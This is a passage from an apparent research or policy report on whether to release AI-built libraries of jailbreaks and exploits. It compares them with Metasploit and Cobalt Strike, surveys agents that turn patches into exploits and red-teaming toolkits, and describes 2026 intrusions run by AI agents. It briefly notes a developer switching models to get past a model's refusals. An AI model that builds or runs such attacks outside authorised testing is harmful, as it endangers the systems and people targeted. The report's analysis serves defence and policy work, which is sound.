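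Jailbreaks fall between these cases. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, but unlike a software patch, the update usually doesn't stop an attack completely. If people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't make them install a safer version. A library of jailbreaks should therefore help defenders most when it covers models that a developer controls and can retest quickly.

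Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody's decision would count. They recommend asking, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also advise against judging the risk only by the most capable attackers, such as governments, because many attackers have fewer resources.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that a tool doesn't need to be scientifically new to be worrying. Attackers and defenders have unequal resources, so anything that reduces the resources an attack needs can matter. Researchers who build attack agents have often said that their prototypes were too weak for real misuse, but Happe and colleagues consider this defence much less convincing now that the underlying models have improved. The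 improvement may not even come from the tool's developer, since a user can replace its model with a stronger one.

Happe and colleagues also explain why coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the affected party privately and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw, works poorly for general attack agents. Researchers who find an exploit can warn one vendor, but an agent that can attack many kinds of system has no single affected party. Researchers who build a jailbreak library have fewer developers to contact, though a method that carries over to other models may affect models they never tested.

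Others defend continued publication. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attack research is essential for finding threats and testing assumptions, and that the field should reward defensive work more, not publish fewer attacks. It attributes part of the problem to how slowly defensive ideas become deployed protection. For an attack library, this delay may favour attackers even though both sides have the same copy, if attackers can use it at once while defenders take months to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer the balance towards defence as an open question, and warns that well-intentioned research can make risks worse.

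### If an agent can build the library itself

Every objection to releasing a library is weaker if an attacker can tell a general agent to build one. GPT-2 prompted a similar argument. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of this text-generating model because people might misuse them. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that an attacker could do the same, which would make partial release futile.

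The argument that attackers could do this work themselves is different from the excuse that another researcher will publish anyway, and Shevlane and Dafoe agree that it should count. Agents have made it much stronger than it was in 2019. *Jailbreak Foundry* mainly used commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for its half-hour conversions.

Software patches provide a harder test because a patch shows what a vendor changed but doesn't include an attack on the old version. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws, all of which people had already exploited in a Google reward programme. The agent had no internet access and had to produce a proof of concept that crashed an unpatched system. It succeeded on 56 flaws. Each success took 11.9 minutes and cost $2.49 on average.

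Those averages leave out the failures, which took longer and cost more. Including them, the cost was

100 × $4.02 / 56 ≈ $7.18 per flaw reproduced

where $4.02 is the average cost over all 100 flaws. The same calculation gives about 35 minutes per reproduced flaw. With repeated attempts, the total rose to 64. Pu and colleagues inspected the successes from the main run by hand to confirm that the crashes came from the right flaws. However, a crash is a long way from control of a machine, and the agent relied on a specialised set of tools that the researchers had built for it.

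Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) went further and tested for working exploits in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, which describes a patch as "a roadmap to the bug". They tested Claude Mythos Preview on patches for Firefox and Windows kernel flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model used 18 of 21 Windows flaws to crash the system, the first within 31 minutes. It produced eight distinct exploits, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* puts the cost at less than $2,000 per exploit and adds that Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. The article mistakenly reports the 18 crashes as 18 exploits.

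The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that all eight exploits were ready within 18 hours, while Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90 percent of an organisation's devices. It also quotes Anthropic's caution that a real campaign "still requires further work". Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports the researchers' view that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. They based this judgement on tests that specialists ran, and did not measure what a novice could do.

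An earlier Anthropic test had similar results on Linux. Mythos Preview picked out 40 of 100 known kernel flaws as potentially exploitable and built exploits for more than half of the 40. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that one exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas such work had previously taken skilled researchers days to weeks.

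Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so the reply would be stronger if models that anybody can download could do the same work. The security company Anyday Security claims that they can in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (November 2026). It says that the open-weight model GLM-5.3, working from only the advisory and the patch, reached at least a crash on more than 200 patched flaws in browsers and operating systems. It also says that 80 percent of the working exploits had no public counterpart, and reports a median cost of $25.42. But Anyday Security sells a service based on these exploits, gives the number of flaws it tried only as "hundreds", and doesn't say how many of the 200 were working exploits rather than just crashes. Its figures need to be checked by independent researchers.

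Researchers disagree about the cost of generating exploits with AI, partly because they count different things. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes exploit generation with leading models as "often highly resource-intensive". A crash for about $7 and a full exploit for up to $2,000 are both cheap compared with weeks of an expert's time, but only the full exploit gives an attacker control.

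Based on the evidence from patches, withholding a library of known exploits would probably delay a well-equipped attacker by hours or days. It is less informative about jailbreaks, where the nearest evidence is how quickly agents turn papers into attacks. If agents make packaging easy, the case for releasing libraries is also weaker, because defenders can build their own and lose less when somebody withholds one.

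### What each side would have to show

Anyone who argues that a library adds no meaningful risk must show that building an equivalent one costs little compared with the rest of an attack. The cost of producing a crash or an exploit for one flaw is only part of that total, because an attacker who doesn't know which flaw will be useful may have to pay for many. Opponents of the library must show that the saving would lead more people to attack, or the same people to attack more often. Saving $2,000 per exploit would probably make little difference to a group that expects to earn millions, but it could determine whether someone with a small budget tries at all.

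How much it helps to delay attackers by withholding a library depends on how quickly defenders can act. For a newly patched Windows flaw, a ready-made exploit would have saved an attacker at most 5.7 hours, about 3 percent of the seven days that patches typically take to spread. Rebuilding 30 published jailbreaks takes less than a day, which is too short for most developers to retrain a model. Recreating *RedDarwin*'s 72 candidates would take about three weeks if an agent developed them one at a time at seven hours each, though an attacker with more computing power could work on several at once. The case for withholding is therefore stronger for new attacks derived from published ones than for copies of published attacks, provided that defenders would use the extra weeks.

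A library makes the most difference to people who have enough skill to use it but not enough to do without it. An agent may lower both thresholds. Defenders of release have to show that somebody with little training can get an ordinary agent to build something about as good as the finished library, even though agents sometimes refuse and don't always reproduce published attacks reliably. Opponents have to show that such a person would succeed with the library and fail without it. The patch experiments can't settle this, because specialists designed the tools and ran the tests. Researchers could test it directly by giving two groups of novices the same agent and papers, and giving only one group the library.

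## How these systems compare with exploit frameworks

Public collections of software attacks have existed for more than twenty years. Their history gives some evidence about what attackers do when ready-made attacks are easy to get. Lawmakers have already written rules with such tools in mind.

### What the existing collections package

Metasploit is an open-source exploit framework that the programmer H. D. Moore started in 2003 and the security company Rapid7 has owned since 2009. It consists of modules, short programs that each exploit a particular flaw or do a supporting job such as scanning a network. Every module takes its settings in the same form, so somebody who has learned to run one can run the others without reading their code. Penetration testers use Metasploit on their clients' systems and students practise with it, but criminals can download it too.

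OffSec, a security training company, maintains Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits and proofs of concept. The archive keeps entries more or less as their authors wrote them, in whatever programming language each author chose. A user has to work out how to run an entry and may have to change it first. Many entries therefore need more work before they can serve as attack templates the way Metasploit modules do.

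Atomic Red Team, from the security company Red Canary, is mainly for defenders. It contains small tests that each imitate one attacker technique and are labelled using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of these techniques. Most of the tests don't exploit a flaw. A security team runs a test on its own machines to check whether its alarms go off.

Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, covers the stage after a break-in. Red teams use it to control the machines they have entered and to imitate how a real intruder would move through a network.

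A newly published flaw becomes a Metasploit module only if somebody writes one. A volunteer or a Rapid7 employee studies the public description, the patch or an existing proof of concept, writes a program to the framework's standard and submits it on GitHub. The maintainers review it and may ask for changes before they accept it. Exploit modules also carry a reliability rank, so users can see which ones might crash the target.

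In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues found public exploit code for only 24,133 of the 192,035 flaws on record at the end of 2022. Exploit-DB had code for 20,604 of these, GitHub for 4,049 and Metasploit for 1,905. Most new code now appears on GitHub, which gained 1,591 exploits in 2022, compared with 196 for Exploit-DB and 94 for Metasploit.

### Public exploit code and later attacks

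Attackers use flaws with public exploit code far more often than flaws without it. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, from 2021, covers 59,695 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5 percent of them, attackers had exploited 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent fell into both groups. The exploitation rates are therefore

with public code: 1.3 / 6.5 = 20 percent

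without public code: (3.7 − 1.3) / (100 − 6.5) ≈ 2.6 percent

which is nearly an eightfold difference. The same figures show that attackers often manage without public code, since about 65 percent of the exploited flaws had none. But the exploited flaws with code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) also gives public code a lot of weight. EPSS is a free model that estimates how likely someone is to try to exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues report that in the third version, published exploit code moved the scores more on average than any other class of information. The single variable with the largest effect was the number of references in a flaw's public entry, and the presence of code in Exploit-DB came fourth. In June 2026, Empirical Security's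 *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version that recognises exploit code better, but the announcement gives no weights for it.

A Metasploit module is an especially strong sign that attackers will try to exploit a flaw. Of the flaws with a module in December 2022, 60.5 percent drew exploitation attempts over the next 30 days, compared with 53.2 percent of those on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited and about 4 percent of all flaws. But flaws with modules made up only 14.9 percent of those that drew attempts over those 30 days.

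Published exploit code can be a good predictor of attacks without causing them, because some flaws attract both the researchers who publish code and the criminals who attack. These flaws are easy to exploit, affect widely used software and give an attacker a lot of control. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found that the types of flaw with the most public proofs of concept tend to be easy to exploit and high in impact.

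An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flaws are attractive to attackers. Attackers exploit 40 percent of the attractive flaws and 2 percent of the others, whether or not public code exists. Researchers publish code for 75 of the attractive flaws and 50 of the others.

| | Flaws | Exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | 125 | 31 | 24.8% |
| No public code | 875 | 27 | 3.1% |

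In this example, attackers exploit flaws with published code eight times as often as flaws without it, even though the code doesn't influence the attackers' choices. The gap in the Kenna data is about the same size, so that gap alone can't show that publication causes attacks.

Timing should be more informative, because researchers can compare attacks before and after exploit code is released. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* reports that detections of exploitation rise fivefold after release. In Volume 7, exploitation came 98 days earlier on average when the code preceded the patch than when it followed. Kenna and Cyentia tested two explanations that would have favoured early release, including that early code prompts defenders to install fixes sooner. However, defenders took 63 days on average when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did.

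There was little evidence for the other possibility, that early code only helps sensors notice attacks already under way. Most sensors recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern written in advance. If attacks had been going on unseen, detections should surge as soon as a signature is in place. Sensors detected an attack somewhere on the signature's first day for 17 percent of flaws, but that day accounted for less than 0.2 percent of all recorded activity. Signatures also tended to arrive later when the code came before the patch.

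Kenna and Cyentia write that they ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but they did not test whether the flaws with early code were more attractive to begin with. In some cases, attacks already under way may have prompted researchers to examine a flaw and publish code before the vendor had a fix.

Exploitation dates are also unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the exploitation dates of 3,758 flaws back to their sources. Most were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, not the day of an attack, and 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a large batch. In a first version of their data, one collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation, which produced 40 percent of the dates. A study using such data would find that attacks begin on the day exploit code is published, regardless of when they actually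 began.

EPSS has a related weakness because its sensors detect only attacks that have signatures, and a signature is probably easier to write when the exploit is public. The sensors also count every attempt, successful or not, and can't distinguish criminals from researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues doubt that researchers account for much of the activity.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with 26 other large firms outside China. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by at least two-thirds, and the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, but the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk says this fits with attackers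 having limited capacity and picking the flaws likely to give the best return.

Mosk's estimates rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase, and they cover only the first months. Most of the additional code was for additional flaws, so the study doesn't show what happens to a particular flaw when someone publishes an exploit for it. It is still relevant to how much a bigger collection matters. If attackers already have more exploits than they can use, extra templates would add little unless they also save them time.

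Overall, the evidence suggests that public exploit code makes attacks on a flaw easier and more widespread. The evidence is much weaker on whether the code determines which flaws attackers choose. No estimate exists of how much a Metasploit module adds once a proof of concept is public, which would be the closest parallel to turning a published jailbreak into a skill.

### The attempt to control Cobalt Strike

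Metasploit's developers can't choose who uses it, because anybody can download it. Cobalt Strike's developers have tried to choose their users by selling licences to organisations they have vetted. Criminals got round this with cracked copies, which are altered to run without a valid licence. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes criminals downloading unlicensed copies from illegal marketplaces. State-sponsored groups have also used the tool, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*.

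In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service. Microsoft reports that they had taken over more than 80 percent of the service's IT system by the time they demanded a ransom, and that the service, an organisation of more than 100,000 people, went offline. Over two years, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

In April 2023 Fortra, which had bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, announced a joint campaign to remove illegal copies of the tool. Its partners were Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about threats. In *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, Microsoft says that removing illegal copies of a legitimate product was a larger and more complicated job than its previous work, which had concentrated on disrupting the control systems of one malware family at a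 time. The partners took legal action and sent takedown notices to the companies hosting the copies. ITPro reports that Fortra seized more than 200 malicious domains. An international police operation also took hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers offline in June 2024, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline*.

In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. According to an SC Media segment sponsored by Fortra, the time between detecting a cracked copy and dealing with it had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

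These figures come from the company that sells Cobalt Strike, and they count copies, not attacks. An attacker who switched to another tool would lower the count without attacking less. The campaign probably made Cobalt Strike harder to misuse, but the 80 percent drop doesn't show that crime fell.

The campaign against Cobalt Strike would be hard to repeat against an attack library. Cobalt Strike's users control infected machines from a server on the internet, which investigators can find and a hosting company can shut down. A folder of written skills needs no such server. The nearest equivalent would be for a model provider to close the user's account, but as with NeuroSploit, this works only while the user relies on a commercial model.

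### Toolkits for attacking AI models

The nearest equivalents of Metasploit for AI models are red-teaming toolkits. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe the main ones and present a competing product from their company, Dreadnode. Dheekonda also helped create Microsoft's PyRIT.

PyRIT is a programming library for building tests from attacks, converters that change the form of a message, and scorers that evaluate the answer. It handles images, audio and video as well as text. NVIDIA's Garak works more like a scanner, which users set up and run from the command line. It has dozens of test categories, covering hallucination and bias as well as security. Promptfoo reads its tests from a settings file, which makes them easy to repeat after the model changes.

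Dheekonda and colleagues say that all three toolkits expect an operator to know which attack suits which target, write code or settings, and interpret the output. If an attack fails, the operator has to build another test. Dreadnode's agent has a catalogue of more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a message (some borrowed from PyRIT) and 130 scorers. Pairing each attack with each transformation gives more than 20,000 combinations (45 × 450), far more than a person could try by hand. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the parts, runs the test and writes a report.

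There is little evidence for the reduction "from weeks to hours" claimed in the paper's subtitle. The three-hour test on Llama Scout covered 68 goals, with about ten attacks for each. Help Net Security notes that a full assessment takes days, that Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, and that nobody has formally compared the agent with expert human testers. Dheekonda told the site that skilled people still do better on unfamiliar targets and on tasks that need long chains of reasoning.

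This agent shares features with both exploit frameworks and systems that read papers. It does the operator's work, but it uses a catalogue that Dreadnode maintains, whereas AutoRedTeamer searches the literature and adds the attacks it finds to its library.

### Frameworks and paper-reading agents, feature by feature

| | Exploit frameworks | AI red-teaming toolkits | Agents that read papers |
|---|---|---|---|
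| Who writes the attacks | Volunteers and company staff | Volunteers and company staff | An agent, from papers and code |
| What limits new additions | Skilled people's time | Skilled people's time | Computing cost and checking |
| Skill needed to use them | Choosing and setting up a module | Programming, or plain language with an agent | Directing an agent |
| Main check on reliability | Human review | Human review | Automated tests, some human review |
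| New attacks | People write them | New combinations of stored parts | Some systems revise and combine attacks |
| Effect of a fix | Attack fails wherever the fix is installed | Attack often becomes less successful | Same, but an agent may revise the attack |
| Detection | Signatures for known exploits | Model provider's monitoring | Model provider's monitoring |

The biggest practical difference is how fast the collections grow. Metasploit gained modules for 94 flaws in 2022, while CVE-GENIE, an agent system that starts from a flaw's public entry, produced exploits for 428 flaws in one study. The counts aren't equivalent, because a Metasploit module has to work for other people on systems its author has never seen, while CVE-GENIE's exploits only had to work on the copy of the software it had built. Metasploit's maintainers also leave out exploits that few testers would need. Even with these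 differences, an agent can produce attacks much faster than people can review them.

Attacks packaged this quickly are less reliable. In tests by TermiAgent's developers, 11 of the 30 exploits the system had packaged didn't work. The success rates of *Paper2Skill*'s copies of published jailbreaks differed from those of the originals by about 17 percentage points on average. A Metasploit module can also fail, but a person has looked at it, and its rank gives some warning. Agents can make up for unreliable templates by trying several, as long as failed attempts use few resources and nobody notices them.

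The user of an exploit framework still has to find out what software the target runs, choose a matching module and, if the module fails, work out why. An agent can do much of this work, which is why TermiAgent was able to use Metasploit's own exploits as part of its store. The two kinds of system can therefore be used together, and a framework becomes easier to misuse once an agent can operate it.

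Unlike a Metasploit module, which runs for whoever starts it, an agent can also fail because its underlying model refuses the task. Help Net Security reports that the model behind Dreadnode's agent sometimes declined to set up legitimate tests because it treated the goal as harmful. Dreadnode used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 in the Llama Scout study for this reason. Refusals offer limited protection, since an attacker can switch models as Dreadnode did.

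A well-known exploit tends to produce similar network traffic each time, so defenders can write a signature to detect it. A jailbreak skill produces different messages for each goal, which leaves less fixed text to look for. However, if the target is a hosted model, the company that runs it can review the whole conversation. The attacking model may also have a provider, whose filters can intervene before the attack begins, as OpenAI's default filters did in most of GPT-5.5's runs in *ExploitGym*. If both models run on the attacker's own machines, neither company sees the attack, but the attacker is only practising.

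Help Net Security also points out that authorised tests by agents look much like real attacks by agents, and that tools for detecting either are still immature. Penetration tests that use Metasploit or Cobalt Strike have the same problem, but in those tests the tester and the client agree in advance on what will happen and when.

### Patches and jailbreaks

The comparison with exploit frameworks is weakest when it comes to fixing flaws. Small code changes often fix software flaws, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. For example, researchers have spent over a decade studying images that fool classifiers and have made little progress in preventing these attacks.

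Patches take a long time to reach every machine, though. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the typical company fixed 15.5 percent of its open flaws each month. If every flaw had that chance of being fixed each month, the share still open after a year would be

(1 − 0.155)¹² ≈ 13 percent

Patching times vary widely around the average. Kenna and Cyentia found that organisations fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but take about 900 days to fix half of those in their Linux and SAP software. An exploit module can therefore remain useful for years against the slowest organisations.

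Jailbreaks tend to become less effective gradually. The 30 published attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* had an average success rate of 78.8 percent against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29.5 percent, without modification, against the much newer GPT-5.1. This comparison is only a rough guide to durability, because the two models differ in many ways besides their jailbreak defences, and some of the attacks were published after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out.

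An exploit works on unpatched machines and fails on patched ones, so its usefulness to an attacker depends on how many machines remain unpatched. Every user of a hosted model has the same version, and an attack's usefulness depends on how many tries it needs. At a success rate of 10 percent per try, an attacker would need about seven independent tries for an even chance of at least one success. Limits on repeated attempts can therefore protect a model even when nobody can fix the underlying weakness, but they do little for a machine on which an exploit works the first time.

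Sinha and colleagues don't accept that this makes AI fundamentally different, because conventional security also has problems that nobody can patch away. One is Spectre, a class of weakness in the design of modern processors. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to route internet traffic. It is insecure but too widely used to replace. In both cases defenders fix particular attacks where they can, make others harder and add layers of protection.

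One recommendation is to treat an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Software security already makes this distinction. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of mistake, while each CVE entry identifies one flaw in one product. A Metasploit module usually corresponds to a CVE entry, but a jailbreak skill is closer to a CWE type because it describes a method that may work on many models, including future ones.

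On this view, counting templates is a poor way to compare the two kinds of collection. Metasploit needs thousands of modules because each covers so little, while a jailbreak library with a few dozen skills may cover every major model to some degree. A skill remains usable after one product is fixed, and an agent that can revise its skills, as *RedDarwin*'s does, may restore some of their lost effectiveness. But if several skills rely on the same weakness, one change in training could make them all less effective, whereas a software patch rarely protects against more than a few exploits.

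### How the law treats attack tools

Lawmakers have had to account for testers and criminals using the same programs. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, the 2001 treaty known as the Budapest Convention, requires member states to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute devices and computer programs designed or adapted primarily for illegal access to a computer, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. This applies only if the person intends somebody to use the tool for one of these offences.

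The second paragraph of Article 6 exempts tools that people make or share for purposes other than committing an offence, such as authorised testing or protecting computer systems. Someone who publishes a Metasploit module for testers is therefore in a very different legal position from someone who sells the same module to a criminal gang. Member states may also opt out of most of the article, so the rule differs between countries.

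Export controls take less account of intent. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. In 2013 they added systems for generating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or run outside instructions. They also added the technology for developing it.

In May 2015, the US government proposed rules to carry this out and received almost 300 comments, many of which raised concerns about legitimate research (Federal Register, 2022). Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* explains that the control on technology would have covered proofs of concept and automated vulnerability generators. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) warned that on this reading Metasploit would need an export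 licence. That concern applied mainly to its commercial edition, because the arrangement doesn't control software in the public domain, which includes open-source testing tools.

The US government withdrew its proposal and went back to the other states to renegotiate. The Federal Register lists three changes that followed in December 2017:

- The controls on hardware and software now refer to "command and control", which describes malicious tools more precisely.
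- The control on technology no longer covers what people exchange in order to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident.
- The control on software no longer covers products that only provide ordinary updates.

EU Regulation 2021/821 includes the Wassenaar entries in its list of controlled items, along with their exception for software in the public domain. It also lets governments require a licence for unlisted surveillance products if the buyer might use them for repression or serious human rights violations. That provision covers products designed to monitor people covertly, so it would rarely apply to an attack library.

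These rules apply most clearly to libraries of software exploits. A library like TermiAgent's contains the same kind of material as Metasploit, so it too would presumably be legal to publish for testing but potentially criminal to supply to someone for a break-in. An agent that writes exploits on request might also count as a system for generating intrusion software if its developer sold it abroad instead of publishing it.

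Jailbreak libraries are much harder to classify under Article 6, which applies to tools meant for certain offences, because it isn't clear that jailbreaking is one of them. A person who uses their own account to get forbidden text out of a chatbot has probably broken the provider's terms, but whether that is illegal access depends on national law, and the question may never have come before a court. The case for illegal access is stronger if the attacker gets an agent to hand over other people's files. What the attacker does with a chatbot's answer may also be a crime, but usually not one that Article 6 lists.

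It is also unclear whether a skill counts as a computer program. *Claudini* stores programs in the ordinary sense, while *Paper2Skill* stores written instructions, which a court might see as closer to a manual. An agent can carry out either. A law limited to code would miss much of what these libraries contain, but extending it to instructions could also cover the research papers they came from.

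Export law could also restrict developers who limit access to a library as a precaution more than those who publish it openly. Software counts as being in the public domain only if people may pass it on without restrictions other than copyright. An openly published library would qualify, but one whose recipients must each agree not to share the files might not. If that library contained controlled software, its developers could need a licence to send it to a researcher abroad.

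## What has been seen in real attacks

In 2026, security companies and government agencies reported a series of intrusions by attackers who used AI agents. In most of them, the agents ran existing tools and exploits. A few attackers had AI write exploits for known, patched flaws, and some tried a skill made from old bug reports. None of these cases is a confirmed criminal use of an attack library built from research papers.

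### Agents that run existing attacks

Most of the cases involve tools that Google calls agentic offensive frameworks (*ARTEX and Friends*, 2026). In these tools, a language model does much of the work that a human operator does in Metasploit, such as deciding what to try next. Many are open-source products for penetration testers, and criminals can download them too. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system.

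CyberStrikeAI, one of the best-documented examples, was an open-source penetration testing platform that combined attack planning and execution with human oversight and a record the user could replay. According to its GitHub page, it was to be used only on systems the user owned or had permission to test.

The security company TrendAI analysed an operation in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI with 44 agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Kaspersky found another campaign, against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. After the attackers had broken in, CyberStrikeAI helped them get from exploring a network to controlling all of it.

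Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* traces an intrusion into Amazon's cloud service that involved eight user identities in four accounts over 16 days. At one point the attacker's software sent 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. No person could type that fast, but an ordinary script could send requests at that rate, so the speed alone doesn't show that an AI model was making the decisions.

In all of these cases, CyberStrikeAI took over work from a human operator. The cases are relevant to what happens once an agent has attacks to run, but none involves an agent that learns attacks from papers.

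The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. About two months later, it discontinued the open-source version because attackers were abusing it, and permanently removed the code from GitHub and similar sites. By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks, which are separate copies that their owners can keep developing. Some were still available on November 30, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ThreatBook warned that such copies might not be safe to use. It is replacing the open-source version with a product called CyberStrikeAI Pro, so it may also have had a business reason for the decision.

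People kept setting up ARTEX, a similar framework, in large numbers after its code was removed from GitHub. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and that 7,596 of them (90 percent) first appeared after the removal. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a panel that changed its address could count more than once, and some panels may belong to legitimate testers. The figures also don't show how many panels there would have been without the removal.

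The most detailed of several investigations concerns a group that Cisco's Talos research team calls UAT-10147, which left a server full of its files open to the internet. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) uses the files to reconstruct an operation against a Vietnamese government server. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* reports that more than 200 of the 6,360 files showed strong signs of being written with AI, and that the group's logs recorded scans of more than 650,000 systems.

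All of the group's confirmed break-ins exploited old flaws that already had patches. One exploit worked on 24 of 13,028 machines that ran a particular web hosting program, or 0.18 percent. Many of the others had presumably installed the fix. A success rate that low would make an attack pointless if a person had to carry out each attempt, but it can still be worthwhile when software makes 13,000 attempts with little human effort. AI seems to have helped UAT-10147 attack more targets without improving its methods.

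Other operators also covered a lot of ground:

- One person ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days, about four a day, and reached 48 systems, according to VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*.
- Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, with Taiwan's emergency services among the targets.
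- In a case that Google reported in September, agents took over a cloud resource and then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours (ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

These cases suggest that agents let one attacker reach more targets, even without a library of methods from research. But nobody knows what the same operators would have achieved with ordinary scripts, so the figures don't measure how much the agents helped. The figures also come mostly from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

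### Exploits written from patches

The November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), describes the most important case of AI writing exploits. GTIG researchers found an exposed server that held a framework they named exploit_agent, which used several language models, some commercial and some running on the operator's own machines.

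Exploit_agent monitored widely used web software for patches. When a patch appeared, it compared the old and new code, inferred the flaw, wrote a draft exploit and ran it, all without a person directing the steps. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that GTIG had found no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets in the previous edition of its report, two months earlier.

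The server also held stolen data, so the operator had certainly broken into at least one system. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. But the same server held scripts for guessing passwords and installing hidden remote-control programs on web servers, and some of the data may have come from break-ins that used those. According to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with the system. Without that number, the case shows that criminals have built and used such a pipeline, but not how well it works.

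Google did not name a group or state either. It inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian. This is fairly weak evidence, because attackers can copy other people's code or plant misleading comments.

The case is also narrower than some coverage implies. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack with no human involved at any stage. But in the sentence he quotes, Google claims full automation only for "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That claim doesn't cover what happened inside a victim's network afterwards, and a person had to set up the framework. Google also has a commercial interest, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's AI defence product alongside the findings.

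Exploit_agent is closer to this report's subject than CyberStrikeAI because it turned public technical information into working attacks, as CVE-GENIE does in the laboratory. However, it worked from the patch rather than a paper about the flaw. It is unclear whether it kept its exploits for later use. If it did, they would form a library much like TermiAgent's.

GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws than to search for unknown ones, because the material to analyse is limited. This fits with the low cost of deriving exploits from patches in laboratory tests, and with an attack on servers running PaperCut's print management software. After PaperCut disclosed two flaws in late summer, defenders used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Riley reports that attackers hit hundreds of organisations four days after the disclosure,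 probably also using language models to build their exploits. In one organisation, they had administrator control of the network within minutes.

After vendors patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. A system that builds a library automatically from public code would therefore need to test each entry before keeping it. A tested library could also become more valuable to attackers, since working exploits become harder to find among the useless ones.

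### Stored knowledge in attackers' hands

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the closest thing to an attack library in a real attacker's hands. Google saw attackers experiment with a skill for Anthropic's Claude Code published on GitHub. The skill contained knowledge distilled from more than 85,000 real flaws that WooYun, a Chinese bug-reporting platform, collected between 2010 and 2016.

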